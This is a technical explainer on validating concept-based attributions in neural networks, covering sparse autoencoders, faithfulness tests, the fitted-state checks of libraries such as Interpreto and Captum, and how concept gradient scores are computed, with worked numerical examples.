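# Validating concept-based attributions: fitted-state checks and tests of faithfulness

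## Concept models, concept scores and faithfulness

A concept-based attribution is a score for how much a human-readable concept, such as "stripes" or "negative sentiment", contributed to a neural network's output. Older attribution methods in explainable AI score the pixels of an image or the words of a text to show which parts of the input the network was sensitive to. A heatmap over a photograph of a zebra doesn't show whether the stripes or the animal's outline mattered, since both lie on the same pixels. Concept-based methods try to answer such questions by using the numbers inside the network.

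Each layer of a network produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each input or, in a language model, for each token (a word or a piece of one). Choosing one layer as a split point divides the network f into two parts: h, which turns the input x into an activation a, and g, which turns a into the output, so that f(x) = g(h(x)). A concept model is a separate model that translates activations into concept activations, one number per concept for how strongly that concept is present. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, call each concept a "virtual neuron", meaning a function that takes an activation and returns a single number. An analyst fits the concept model after the network is trained, and it plays no part in computing the network's output.

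### Concepts from examples and concepts from activations

In the older approach, the analyst defines the concept by examples. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, take photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs, pass both through h, and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in activation space. The vector perpendicular to it, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector (CAV) for stripes, and the further an activation lies along it, the more of the concept it contains. Some of their experiments needed only 30 images. One drawback is that the analyst has to think of the concept beforehand. Another is that the classifier returns a vector for any set of pictures, even a randomly chosen one, as Kim and colleagues point out.

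The alternative is to look for recurring patterns in the activations and then ask what they mean. These methods stack the activations of many inputs as the rows of a matrix A and find two smaller matrices, Z and D, such that A ≈ ZDᵀ. Each row of Z holds the concept activations for one input. The columns of D, the dictionary, are directions in activation space, one per concept. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that the common discovery methods all minimise the same reconstruction error and differ only in their constraints. K-means clustering assigns each activation exactly one concept, the centre of its cluster. Principal component analysis (PCA) allows any mixture of concepts but requires orthogonal directions. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows only non-negative values, so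 each activation is a sum of parts that cannot cancel.

These constraints affect which concepts each method finds. PCA captures variation, so it can miss the dog's head in a set of dog pictures if every picture has one. Its concepts also depend heavily on the data. When Fel and colleagues refitted each method on different subsets of images, using the same ResNet50 image classifier throughout, the PCA concepts changed most (an instability score of 0.38, against 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for K-means).

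Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the discovery method most common in work on large language models. The idea behind them is that a network may represent more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own direction and having only a few active at a time. An SAE therefore has many concepts, often more than the activation has dimensions, of which only a few are active for any one input. In the form that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give, with the letters adapted, an encoder computes the concept activations z from the activation a, and a decoder computes a reconstruction â from z:

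z = σ(E(a − d) + e)

â = Dz + d

E and D are matrices, e and d are constant vectors, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. The columns of D are again the dictionary. Training adjusts all four to minimise the loss

L = ‖a − â‖² + λS(z)

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, S(z) penalises having many concepts active, and λ sets the balance between the two. A further small term revives concepts that have stopped activating altogether. In the early version by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, σ replaces negative numbers with zero, S(z) is the sum of the absolute values in z, the encoder matrix is the decoder matrix transposed, and there is no d. Of the two leading newer variants, JumpReLU zeroes everything below a threshold, while BatchTopK keeps a fixed number of the largest values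 in each batch of activations and so can do without the penalty S(z).

The loss includes the activation and its reconstruction but not the network's output. The CAV classifier and the matrix factorisations are also fitted without that output. Fitting a concept model uses only h, so the concepts the analyst gets do not depend on g, the part of the network that acts on the activation.

### A news classifier, step by step

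*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the software library of the same name, describes concept discovery in four steps: split the network, fit the concept model, interpret the concepts and score them. Poché's *Classification Concept-based Explanation Tutorial* applies these steps to DistilBERT, a small language model that others had fine-tuned to sort news items into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech.

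The split point lies after the sixth and last layer, just before the part that chooses the class. There the classifier relies on a single activation, that of a special token whose job is to represent the whole text. Running 1,000 news items through h gives 1,000 activations. To these Poché fits independent component analysis, a relative of PCA that looks for statistically independent directions, with 50 concepts. (A software guard, the fitted-state check, blocks the later steps until this one has run.)

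At this stage the concepts are only numbered. To interpret them, the tutorial feeds in single words and lists the five that activate each concept most. The words for concept 7 are "phelps", "200-meter", "batter", "inning" and "homered", which are plainly about sport. Concept 11 is hard to name because its words are "betting", "saudi", "gambler", "shark" and "kidnapper".

The last step computes an importance score for each concept and class. The tutorial multiplies the concept gradient (the derivative of the class output with respect to the concept activation) by the concept activation, takes the absolute value and averages over the texts. Concept 7 scores highest for Sports, at 0.111, and also for Sci/Tech, at 0.057. Because the score ignores sign, a concept that counts against a class can score as high as one that counts towards it. Words about swimming and baseball may count against Sci/Tech,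 but the score alone doesn't show whether they do.

The same frame allows other choices. *COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) explains sentiment classifiers using NMF as the concept model and a sensitivity analysis instead of the gradient.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and labels

The Sports list looks right, but whether it is right about the network is a question of faithfulness. The usual reference for the term is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the word "faithfulness" to a work from 1985 and insist on keeping the two properties separate.

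Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, trust the classifier when they should, and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the classifier's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human ratings nor users' success can measure faithfulness. They also want faithfulness measured by degree, because every explanation simplifies and someone will always find an input on which it fails.

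Researchers test faithfulness by indirect criteria because nobody can observe a network's "reasoning process" and compare an explanation with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these criteria rest on different assumptions and can give different results. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs eight of them and argues that "faithfulness" refers to an incompletely specified relation between model and explanation. The problem is acute for discovered concepts in image models, where Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, found that each new method had come with its own new measure. A claim that a concept score is faithful is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test the score passed.

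Concept explanations can also persuade through their labels. Cunningham and colleagues graded their labels by having a language model read texts that activate a concept, write a description, and then use the description to predict how strongly other texts would activate it. The grade is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Among the first five concepts of one layer, a concept for the number 5 and some names scored 0.57, and one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. This is a sensible test of a label, but it doesn't measure the concept's effect on the network's output. The shark-and-gambler concept may have a large effect on the output while a concept with an excellent label has none.

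### Encoded information and used information

An activation can contain information that g ignores. Here, information is encoded if a fitted model can recover it from the activation, and used if the output of g depends on it. A concept model shows at most that information is encoded. Just before the scoring step, Poché writes that finding concept directions means "our model has access to them, but not that it uses them".

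A network can encode information that it doesn't need for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences whose main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. They then trained a probe, a classifier that reads a property off the activations, to tell past from present in other sentences. The probe was right 82.8% of the time for one of these networks, compared with 82.9% for the same type of network trained on ordinary, mixed-tense sentences and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When networks of this type started with random word vectors instead, the probe was right only about 61% of the time.

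A more direct test is to take the information away. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with the language model BERT. They trained linear classifiers to find a grammatical property in the activations, deleted the directions the classifiers relied on, and repeated this until no classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the commonest answer. BERT then had to predict words, which it did correctly about 94% of the time before the deletion. The results for two properties show how far readability and use can come apart:

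| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after deletion | After deleting as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe reads both part of speech and phrase boundaries well, but only part of speech matters to the prediction. However, the procedure removes only what a linear classifier can find, so phrase boundaries could survive in a nonlinear form. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that earlier layers may already have used them. Whether information counts as "used" always depends on where the model is split, because the activation can still contain information that h has used but g does not.

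A network can also use information that a probe reads poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count objects and swapped activations between images with different counts. In the middle layers, a probe read the count poorly from the patches containing objects, yet swapping those patches could flip the answer. In the last layers, a probe could read the count from the same patches with over 90% accuracy, but swapping them had no effect. The experiment used one small network and synthetic images, but it shows that a weak readout doesn't prove that the network ignores the information.

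Even with SAE concepts, what a probe detects is only a weak guide to what the network uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer factual questions falsely. They ranked the SAE's 16,384 concepts by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to each. Twelve concepts were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 concepts that ranked high on both flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1% for 16 random concepts.

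### What a concept score depends on

An importance score therefore depends on the network, the concept model (including the data and settings used to build it) and the scoring rule, but it is meant to describe only the network. A score is an artefact when it results from the concept model or the scoring rule rather than from the network's use of the concept.

The scoring rule can mislead in simple ways, as when a dropped sign puts a sports concept at the top of the Sci/Tech list. Artefacts of the concept model are harder to spot, because a model with the wrong concepts can have a lower reconstruction error than one with the right concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained an SAE that could use only 5 concepts at a time. It learned directions that blended correlated features, with a reconstruction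 error of 2.73. A dictionary containing exactly the true features, under the same limit of 5, had an error of 4.88. Training thus pushes the SAE away from the true features. They suggest that in a language model, the concept for "French poetry" might pick up a negative component of "Harry Potter", since the two rarely occur together. A gradient taken along that concept would then mix the influence of both, even though the concept would be labelled only "French poetry".

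Poché and colleagues warn that users can easily mistake their library's outputs for faithful causal explanations. They advise checking these outputs with further tests, such as ablation, which here means removing a concept from the activation and observing the effect on the model's output.

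## What a fitted-state check does and does not guarantee

A library needs a fitted-state check, like the one in the news-classifier example, because creating, training and using a concept model are separate steps in a program, and Python doesn't prevent a programmer from trying to use the model before training it.

### The guard in Interpreto

The object, called an "explainer" in Interpreto, combines the network, cut at one or more split points, with a concept model. Its constructor appears in *Base Classes*, the reference page for the code that the library's concept methods share. The constructor raises an error if the user has not supplied a network with split points. Otherwise, it stores the network and the concept model and sets a private flag (a true-or-false variable), `__is_fitted`, to False.

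The `fit` method trains the concept model on activations. For SAEs, it makes 20 passes over the activations by default, in batches of 1,024, according to Interpreto's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*. When the training function returns, the next line sets a second flag, `concept_model.fitted`, to True. If the first training run crashes, the program never reaches that line.

The guard is a decorator, a piece of Python code that wraps a method and can run before it. `@check_fitted` wraps `encode_activations` and `decode_concepts`, which run the two halves of the concept model, as well as `get_dictionary`, which returns the concept directions, and `concept_output_gradient`, which computes the scores. In EvalML, a library for automated machine learning, the equivalent decorator runs the method if a flag called `_is_fitted` is True and otherwise raises a `ComponentNotYetFittedError`. Interpreto has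 one flag on the explainer and another on the concept model, but whichever one a guard looks up, passing the check shows at most that `fit` ran to its end.

The `overwrite` argument controls whether a new fit may replace an existing one, and it is False by default. In scikit-learn, by contrast, the convention is that a new call to `fit` should discard whatever the previous call learned. With Interpreto's SAEs, even a fit that overwrites may not start afresh. The constructor builds the SAE and `fit` trains that same SAE, so a second run continues from the first run's weights unless the preparation step resets them. Creating a new explainer avoids the problem.

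### Why an untrained SAE needs a guard

Some concept models would probably fail if used before fitting, even without a fitted-state check. According to Interpreto's *Optimization-based Dictionary Learning*, the constructor for methods such as PCA and NMF passes on the number of concepts but not the length of the activations, so no dictionary of the right shape can exist until `fit` runs.

An SAE is a small neural network whose weights are random before training. Interpreto's SAE constructor looks up the length of the activations at the split point and builds the encoder and decoder at full size. The SAE code comes from Overcomplete, a separate library that also supplies most of Interpreto's other concept models. The Kempner Institute's *Vanilla SAE*, a page of Overcomplete's documentation, creates an SAE with 10,000 concepts for activations of length 768 in a single line. Its `encode` and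 `decode` methods already work at that point, although training requires a separate call to `train_sae`.

Without a fitted-state check, an analyst who forgets to fit the SAE could still get scores and labels that look normal. The encoder multiplies the activation by a random matrix and replaces negative results with zero, so about half of the 10,000 concepts are active. A variant that keeps only the k largest values would look even more convincing, because it would have as many active concepts as a trained SAE. The decoder turns these values into a vector of length 768, g computes an output from that vector, and the concept gradient exists. By default, Interpreto then rescales the scores so that their absolute values sum to 1, so their overall size would also look normal. Labelling would work too, because any direction, even a random one, has five words that activate it most.

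Stevens's sample implementation of BatchTopK includes a fallback for an untrained SAE. The activation threshold starts at 0, and if it is still 0 when someone uses the SAE, the code replaces negative values with zero. A comment in the code gives "never trained" as an example of when this happens. A user who skipped training would get numbers and no warning, whereas Interpreto's guard is meant to stop the call.

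### How other libraries handle it

In scikit-learn, anything a model learns from data must have a name that ends in an underscore, such as `coef_` for the coefficients of a linear model. scikit-learn's *check_is_fitted* looks for such a name and raises a `NotFittedError` if it finds none. This check relies on fitting to create something new, so it would not help with an SAE, whose weights exist from the start. A developer can instead write a method that returns True or False. The example in scikit-learn's *__sklearn_is_fitted__ as Developer API* looks up a flag, much as EvalML does. Developers can also mark a model as learning nothing from data, and it then passes automatically.

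Checking that learned quantities exist does not test the model's quality either. In the documentation's own example, the check passes for a logistic regression fitted to two data points.

Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch networks, has no fitted flag for its CAVs. Its `interpret` method looks for saved CAVs on disk and trains any that are missing before computing scores, so a user can't score with an unfitted CAV. But the saved CAVs can be out of date. According to Captum's *Concept-based Interpretability*, the library finds them by folder, model name, concept numbers and layer. The model name is "default_model_id" unless the user chooses another, and none of these identifiers depends on the network's weights. A user who fine-tunes the network and reruns the same script therefore gets the old CAVs combined with the new network's gradients. Similarly, a user who replaces the "stripes"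 images with "dots" but keeps the concept number gets the vector for stripes. The `force_train` option makes Captum retrain regardless, but `interpret` doesn't use it, so the user has to retrain in a separate step first.

### What passes the guard

A fitted-state check can pass even when training has failed. With a learning rate of zero, every weight of an SAE would stay at its random starting value, but Interpreto would still set the flag because `fit` never compares the loss with anything. The same happens when a fit fails because the learning rate is too high or there are too few activations. To detect the failure, the analyst has to read the training log that `fit` returns. Captum can store the accuracy of the classifier behind each CAV, but its scoring code uses only the vector and the class labels, so it treats a CAV from a classifier no better than chance like any other.

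Interpreto's default SAE loss is also incomplete for some SAEs, because it includes only the reconstruction error and not the sparsity penalty S(z). This is fine for BatchTopK, but nothing in the loss pushes a plain SAE to use few concepts, so it can reconstruct activations well without being sparse.

**The wrong split point.** The layers of a transformer usually produce activations of the same length, so a concept model fitted at one layer will run at another. As a partial safeguard, Interpreto stores extracted activations under the name of their split point and raises an error if the requested name is missing (Interpreto, *ModelWithSplitPoints*). But `encode_activations` also accepts an array without a name, and the scoring method lets the user name a split point but does not check that it matches the one used for fitting. With split points at layers 3 and 6, an analyst can fit a concept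 model at layer 6 and compute scores with it at layer 3.

**The wrong granularity.** Granularity is the choice of which activations to extract from a text: those of every token, those of one special token, or averages over words or sentences. Interpreto doesn't store this choice with the activations. Its documentation says only that using the same granularity for fitting and scoring is "highly recommended". By default, the scoring method uses ordinary tokens and leaves out special ones. In the news classifier, the concept model used the activation of a special token, so an analyst who forgot to change the default would leave out the only activation that affects the output at that split point. The mistake should be visible there, because the gradients for the other tokens are zero. At an earlier split point, the remaining layers mix information between tokens, so the scores would look normal.

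The explainer holds the network itself, not a copy, so if the analyst fine-tunes the network, h changes while the concept model stays the same, and the flag remains True. PyTorch Concepts describes a similar separation as intended behaviour in *torch_concepts.nn.CAVEmbeddingToConcept*, which learns its CAVs from frozen activations and never updates them during later training of the main model. Light fine-tuning may do little harm, but the analyst cannot tell from the flag whether the concept model still fits the network.

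Only changes to h have this effect. If fine-tuning changes only g, the activations stay the same and the concept model still fits them. Scores computed afterward will describe the new g, but scores saved earlier will be out of date.

A fitted-state check does not detect a change in the type of data. A concept model fitted to activations from 1,000 news items will describe activations from legal contracts using the same concepts, however badly those concepts fit, and the fitted flag will still be True.

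If a BatchTopK SAE is left in training mode, the concepts it finds in one text depend on which other texts are in the batch. In this mode, it keeps only the largest values across the whole batch. After training, it should switch to a fixed threshold estimated during training, according to the Kempner Institute's *Batch TopK SAE*, another page of Overcomplete's documentation. Suppose an SAE in training mode keeps 50 values per batch, and each text has one activation vector. A text encoded alone can keep 50 concepts, but in a batch of 50 texts, each keeps one on average.

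Interpreto corrects for this by switching the SAE out of training mode after training. According to a comment in its code, Overcomplete doesn't do so, and the mode "changes the `.encode()` method drastically". But Interpreto changes only the SAE's own mode setting, whereas PyTorch's usual command, `eval()`, also changes the mode of every component inside. Overcomplete's documentation gives the example of an SAE with batch normalisation in the encoder. The batch normalisation would stay in training mode and keep rescaling numbers using the averages of the current batch.

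### The check for a differentiable decoder

The scoring method `concept_output_gradient` also checks whether the decoder is differentiable, and raises a `ValueError` if it isn't. The path from a concept activation to the output runs through the decoder, so a decoder without a derivative can't give a concept gradient.

This check depends on the type of concept model, not on whether the model has been trained, since even an untrained SAE has a differentiable decoder. It also relies on a flag, which the constructor shared by Interpreto's PCA, NMF and K-means explainers sets to True without testing anything. For these methods, the check passes because the developers declared the decoder differentiable.

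### Cheap checks for the gaps

Testing the library does not close these gaps. Poché and colleagues report unit tests for all functions, tests on more than 15 network architectures, and sanity checks, such as checking that attribution methods score better than randomised attributions. Such tests can show that the code works, but not that a particular user's concept model is trained and matches the network. Checking this requires information saved at fitting time or a quick test at scoring time.

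| Gap | Cheap check |
|---|---|
| Failed fit | Set the flag only if the reconstruction error on held-out activations is below a threshold |
| SAE that isn't sparse | Count the active concepts per activation |
| Wrong split point | Store the layer's name with the concept model and compare it with the one requested |
| Wrong granularity | Store the granularity and use it as the default for scoring |
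| Changed network | Store a hash of the weights in h and compare it before scoring |
| Different data | Compare the reconstruction error on the new texts with the held-out error |
| Wrong mode | Encode one activation alone and again within a batch, and compare the results |

The threshold for a failed fit can't be a fixed number, because the size of the error depends on the size of the activations. One solution is to divide the error by that of a trivial model that always returns the average activation. A result near 1 means the concept model has learned almost nothing, but it is a matter of judgement how far below 1 the result should be. The threshold detects only failed training, not wrong concepts like those in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiment.

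A hash is a short code computed from the weights that, in practice, changes whenever any weight does. The analyst should compute it after extracting the activations, because extraction can change the hash even without any training. If a network's tokenizer (the part that divides text into tokens) has no padding token, Interpreto adds one during extraction and resizes the network's table of token vectors. Storing the same weights at lower precision also changes the hash.

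A less strict check saves the activations of a few fixed texts along with the concept model. Before scoring, the program runs these texts through the network again, with the split point and granularity it is about to use, and checks that the new activations match the saved ones within a small tolerance. This takes a few short runs of the network, and the same check can detect a changed h, a wrong layer and a wrong granularity.

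Interpreto already includes some of the tools for these checks. Poché and colleagues list metrics for reconstruction error, sparsity and stability (whether refitting gives similar concepts). However, the user has to call them, and `fit` sets its flag without computing them.

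## How a concept gradient is computed

The network does not compute concept activations, so an analyst has to insert the concept model into its computation to take the derivative of the network's output with respect to a concept activation. The resulting concept gradient combines quantities from both models.

### The chain rule through the decoder

Take one input x and one output y, such as the news classifier's score for Sports. Once the encoder has turned the activation a into concept activations z, the decoder and the second part of the network do the rest:

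â = Dz + d

y = g(â)

Interpreto differentiates these two steps together, at the values of z that the encoder returned. The encoder's own derivative plays no part.

Write Dₖ for column k of the dictionary, the direction of concept k. Raising zₖ by a small amount ε moves the reconstruction by εDₖ. The gradient ∇g(â) lists, for each coordinate of the activation, how fast the output rises as that coordinate rises. To get the change in the output, multiply each coordinate's movement by its entry in the gradient and add up the results, which is a dot product. Dividing by ε gives the concept gradient:

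∂y/∂zₖ = Dₖ · ∇g(â)

With a nonlinear decoder, the derivative of the reconstruction with respect to zₖ takes the place of Dₖ, and it can differ from one input to the next. The computation is cheap either way. One backward pass through g yields ∇g(â), and each further concept costs one dot product. (TCAV, the scoring method of Kim and colleagues, uses the same kind of product with a CAV as the direction.)

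Most libraries then multiply by the concept activation, as Interpreto does by default, so that the importance score becomes

sₖ = zₖ × (Dₖ · ∇g(â))

The only part of the score that comes from the network is the function ∇g. The direction Dₖ, the concept activation zₖ, and the point â at which the analyst evaluates ∇g all come from the concept model, and an error in any of them can change the score even if the network stays the same.

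### Multiplying by the concept activation

We multiply the concept gradient by zₖ mainly because the scale of a concept is arbitrary. Making Dₖ ten times longer and zₖ ten times smaller leaves the reconstruction unchanged but makes the gradient ten times larger. An analyst who ranked concepts by gradient alone could therefore move almost any of them to the top by changing its units. The product of the gradient and zₖ stays the same because the two factors of ten cancel.

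Some concept models fix the scale by giving every direction length 1. Even then, the bare gradient has a second problem, because concepts absent from the input have gradients too. An SAE with 10,000 concepts has 10,000 gradients for every text, even if only 50 concepts are active. Multiplying each gradient by zₖ sets the other 9,950 to zero.

If g were linear along Dₖ, setting zₖ to zero would lower the output by exactly the product sₖ. For a curved g, sₖ is a first-order estimate of that drop, calculated as if the slope at the current point stayed constant all the way to zₖ = 0.

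Zero is therefore a baseline, and its meaning depends on the concept model. In an SAE, it means that the concept is inactive. PCA usually subtracts the average activation first, so zero means "average for this dataset", and the score measures the effect of departing from that average. A concept that matters through its absence gets no score. For example, if a fraud detector reacts to a missing signature, the concept "signature" has an activation of zero on the documents that lack one.

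One remedy is to compare two inputs. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) study how the small language model Pythia-70M chooses between "is" and "are" after "The teacher" and "The teachers". They multiply the gradient for the first text by the difference between the two texts' concept activations. A concept for plural nouns that is inactive in "The teacher" can then receive a nonzero score because it is active in "The teachers". When they have only one input, they use zero in place of the second text's activations.

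### Two dictionaries for one network

The dictionary's influence is easiest to see in a simple network whose computation is fully known. Let the activation have two coordinates, a₁ and a₂, and let the output be 2a₁. The output does not depend on a₂, so ∇g is (2, 0) everywhere. For one input, the activation is (1, 0.8), so the output is 2.

Dictionary A has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Dictionary B has (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Neither has a constant vector d, and both reconstruct the activation perfectly:

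A: 1 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.8)

B: 0.4 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1, 0.8)

| Concept | Direction | Concept activation | Concept gradient | Gradient × activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A2 | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | (1, 0) | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| B2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Dictionary A assigns all the attribution to the coordinate that the network uses, while dictionary B assigns most of it to B2, whose direction lies mainly along the coordinate that the network doesn't use. A1 and B1 have the same direction and gradient, but A1 scores 2 and B1 scores 0.8 because B2 accounts for part of the reconstruction. A concept's score can therefore change when the rest of the dictionary changes, even if its own direction stays the same.

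Both sets of scores add up to 2, the network's output. This is no accident, and it is no evidence for either dictionary. Adding the scores of all concepts gives

Σ sₖ = (â − d) · ∇g(â)

and the individual directions have dropped out of the right-hand side. Any two dictionaries with the same reconstruction and the same d have the same total. They differ only in how they divide it.

Removing the concepts wouldn't resolve the question either. Without B2, the activation is (0.4, 0) and the output falls from 2 to 0.8, a drop of exactly 1.2, so the score correctly gives the effect of subtracting B2's direction. But solving the equations for B gives B2 an activation of 1.25a₂, so the inputs that activate B2 most are those with the largest a₂. An analyst who names concepts after their most activating inputs would name B2 after a₂, and would then wrongly report that the network relies heavily on a₂,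 which it never uses. The error arises because the label is based on what the encoder detects, while the score measures the effect of what the decoder adds to the activation, and the two differ in dictionary B.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) compares two ways of choosing which concept to steer in real SAEs, by correlation with a known property or by gradient times activation. Steering means pushing a concept up or down to change that property. Gradient times activation generally picked concepts with a much larger effect on the property, but they were slightly less selective, probably because the score increases with the size of the effect and isn't reduced when a direction also contains something else.

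Nothing in how a concept model is fitted favours A. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error. Cunningham and colleagues' sparsity penalty is 1.8 for A and 1.4 for B, so it would favour B on this activation.

Large networks show a similar ambiguity. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs several times on the same activations from different random starting values. They ranked each SAE's concepts by how much the language model's predictions worsened when they set that concept to zero. They then looked for each concept's direction in another run, counting two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction). In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 top-ranked concepts had no match in the other run, compared with about 27 of 50 concepts picked at random.

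Delisle and Tan trace this to a single direction that accounts for 97% of the variance in GPT-2's activations at the layer they studied. An SAE can reproduce this direction with one concept that points along it, or with several that, like B2, point only partly along it and whose other components cancel out. These SAEs limit how many concepts are active but not how strongly, so the training loss is the same for these solutions, and each run ends up with a different one. When they added a penalty on the size of the concept activations, the share of top-50 concepts with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

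These rankings come from removing concepts rather than from gradients, but a gradient score uses the same decoder directions. The effect also isn't universal. In the two Gemma-2 models, where one direction dominates less, 87% and 92% of the top concepts recurred. A penalty that makes every run agree can still produce a wrong result, as in the small example, where it consistently selects the misleading dictionary.

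*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, sensibly concludes that a map of influences between SAE concepts is a hypothesis about the network's computation that still needs to be tested by experiment. This is because SAE concepts come from whoever is interpreting the network, whereas neurons are part of its architecture.

### Where to evaluate the gradient

In the two-dictionary example, ∇g was constant, but in most networks it varies from point to point. Evaluating it at the wrong point can therefore give an incorrect gradient, even if every direction is correct.

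Suppose the output is g(a) = max(0, a₁ − 0.5), which responds to a₁ only above 0.5. If the network's actual activation has a₁ = 1, the output is 0.5 and the gradient with respect to a₁ is 1. If the concept model reconstructs a₁ as 0.4, the gradient there is 0, so every concept gets a score of 0 even though the network's actual output depends on a₁. The opposite error occurs if the true value is 0.4 and the reconstruction is 1, because concepts then get credit for an output of 0.5 when the network's actual output is 0.

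Interpreto evaluates the gradient at the reconstruction, because it differentiates g applied to the decoder's result. Marks and colleagues avoid the problem by putting back what the concept model left out. They write the activation as the reconstruction plus an error term r = a − â, and hold r fixed while they differentiate:

y = g(Dz + d + r)

∂y/∂zₖ = Dₖ · ∇g(a)

The only change to the formula is that g now receives a, the activation the network produced, instead of â. This removes one of the three places where the score depends on the concept model.

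The error term then needs its own score, since part of the output depends on it. In the threshold example with a single concept of direction 1, the concept activation is 0.4, the error term is 0.6 and the gradient is 1 for both, so the scores are 0.4 for the concept and 0.6 for the error. Giving most of the credit to the unlabelled error term reflects how much the concept model has missed more accurately than giving named concepts all the credit. In the SAEs of Marks and colleagues, the errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations. They noticed that better SAEs tended to leave a smaller share of the total effect to the error terms, and suggested that this share could measure an SAE's quality.

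### Saturation

A gradient at the right point can still mislead, because it describes only the effect of a small change. Suppose the output is y = min(1, z), where z is the concept's activation. The output rises with z until it reaches 1, then stays there. At z = 3, the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times activation, even though removing the concept would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Gradient times activation can also overstate a concept's contribution. Just above a threshold, the gradient is large even though the concept adds little to the output. If the output is max(0, a₁ − 0.5) and a₁ = 0.6, gradient times activation is 0.6, but the output is only 0.1.

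Integrated gradients, a method that Fel and colleagues adapt from pixels to concepts, reduces both errors. It averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the current concept activation and multiplies the average by the length of the path. In the saturated concept example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path from 0 to 3 and 0 afterwards, so the average is 1/3 and the score is 1, which is correct. In practice, programs estimate the average from a limited number of points. Marks and colleagues use ten, starting at the baseline, which would give a score of 1.2 in this example. They found that the plain gradient underestimated effects mainly in the earliest layers, and that averaging helped there. Averaging over ten points takes roughly ten times as much gradient computation.

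Saturation depends partly on which output the analyst chooses. A classifier computes an unbounded score for each class, called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities, which flatten out near 0 and 1. Interpreto uses logits for classification but probabilities for text generation. For a choice between two options, the derivative of the probability p with respect to the difference in logits is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A concept with the same effect on the logit difference in both cases therefore gets a probability gradient about 25 times smaller when p is 0.99, even if that concept is what made p so high.

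The evaluation point and saturation stop mattering if g is linear, which happens when the split point is the penultimate layer and only a weighted sum remains. Fel and colleagues prove that in this case gradient times activation, integrated gradients and two methods that mask concepts all rank concepts optimally, meaning that removing concepts in that order lowers the output as fast as possible. The result does not include the bare gradient, which does not account for how much of the concept is present. The news classifier is close to this case but does not meet the condition, because the classification part of DistilBERT has a small hidden layer.

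However, the theorem assumes a fixed dictionary. The output 2a₁ is linear, so (2, 0) is an optimal set of scores for dictionary A and (0.8, 1.2) is an optimal set for dictionary B. The proof guarantees the best ranking of the analyst's concepts but can't show that they are the right concepts.

### Normalised scores

By default, Interpreto rescales the scores separately for each text and each output, so that their absolute values sum to 1 across all concepts and tokens.

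Normalising the scores can be useful because it puts confident and undecided texts on the same scale, which removes the factor of 25 from the probability example. But readers could mistake the normalised scores for shares of the output, when they are only shares of what the concepts explain.

For the earlier network with output 2a₁ and activation (1, 0.8), suppose the concept model has the single direction (0.28, 0.96). The best fit has a concept activation of about 1.05 and the gradient is 0.56, so the score is 0.59, or 29% of the output of 2. After normalisation the score is 1. A concept model with the single direction (1, 0) would have a score of 2, the whole output, which also becomes 1 after normalisation. The normalised scores therefore don't show that the first concept model leaves out most of the output.

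Normalisation also hides cancellation. If two concepts score +5 and −4, their combined effect is 1, but their normalised scores are 0.56 and −0.44, the same as for scores of +0.05 and −0.04. When normalised scores are averaged over many texts, a text on which the concepts hardly affect the output counts as much as one on which they determine it.

Setting the `normalization` argument to False returns the raw scores, so their total can be compared with the network's actual output.

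### Concepts without a fixed direction

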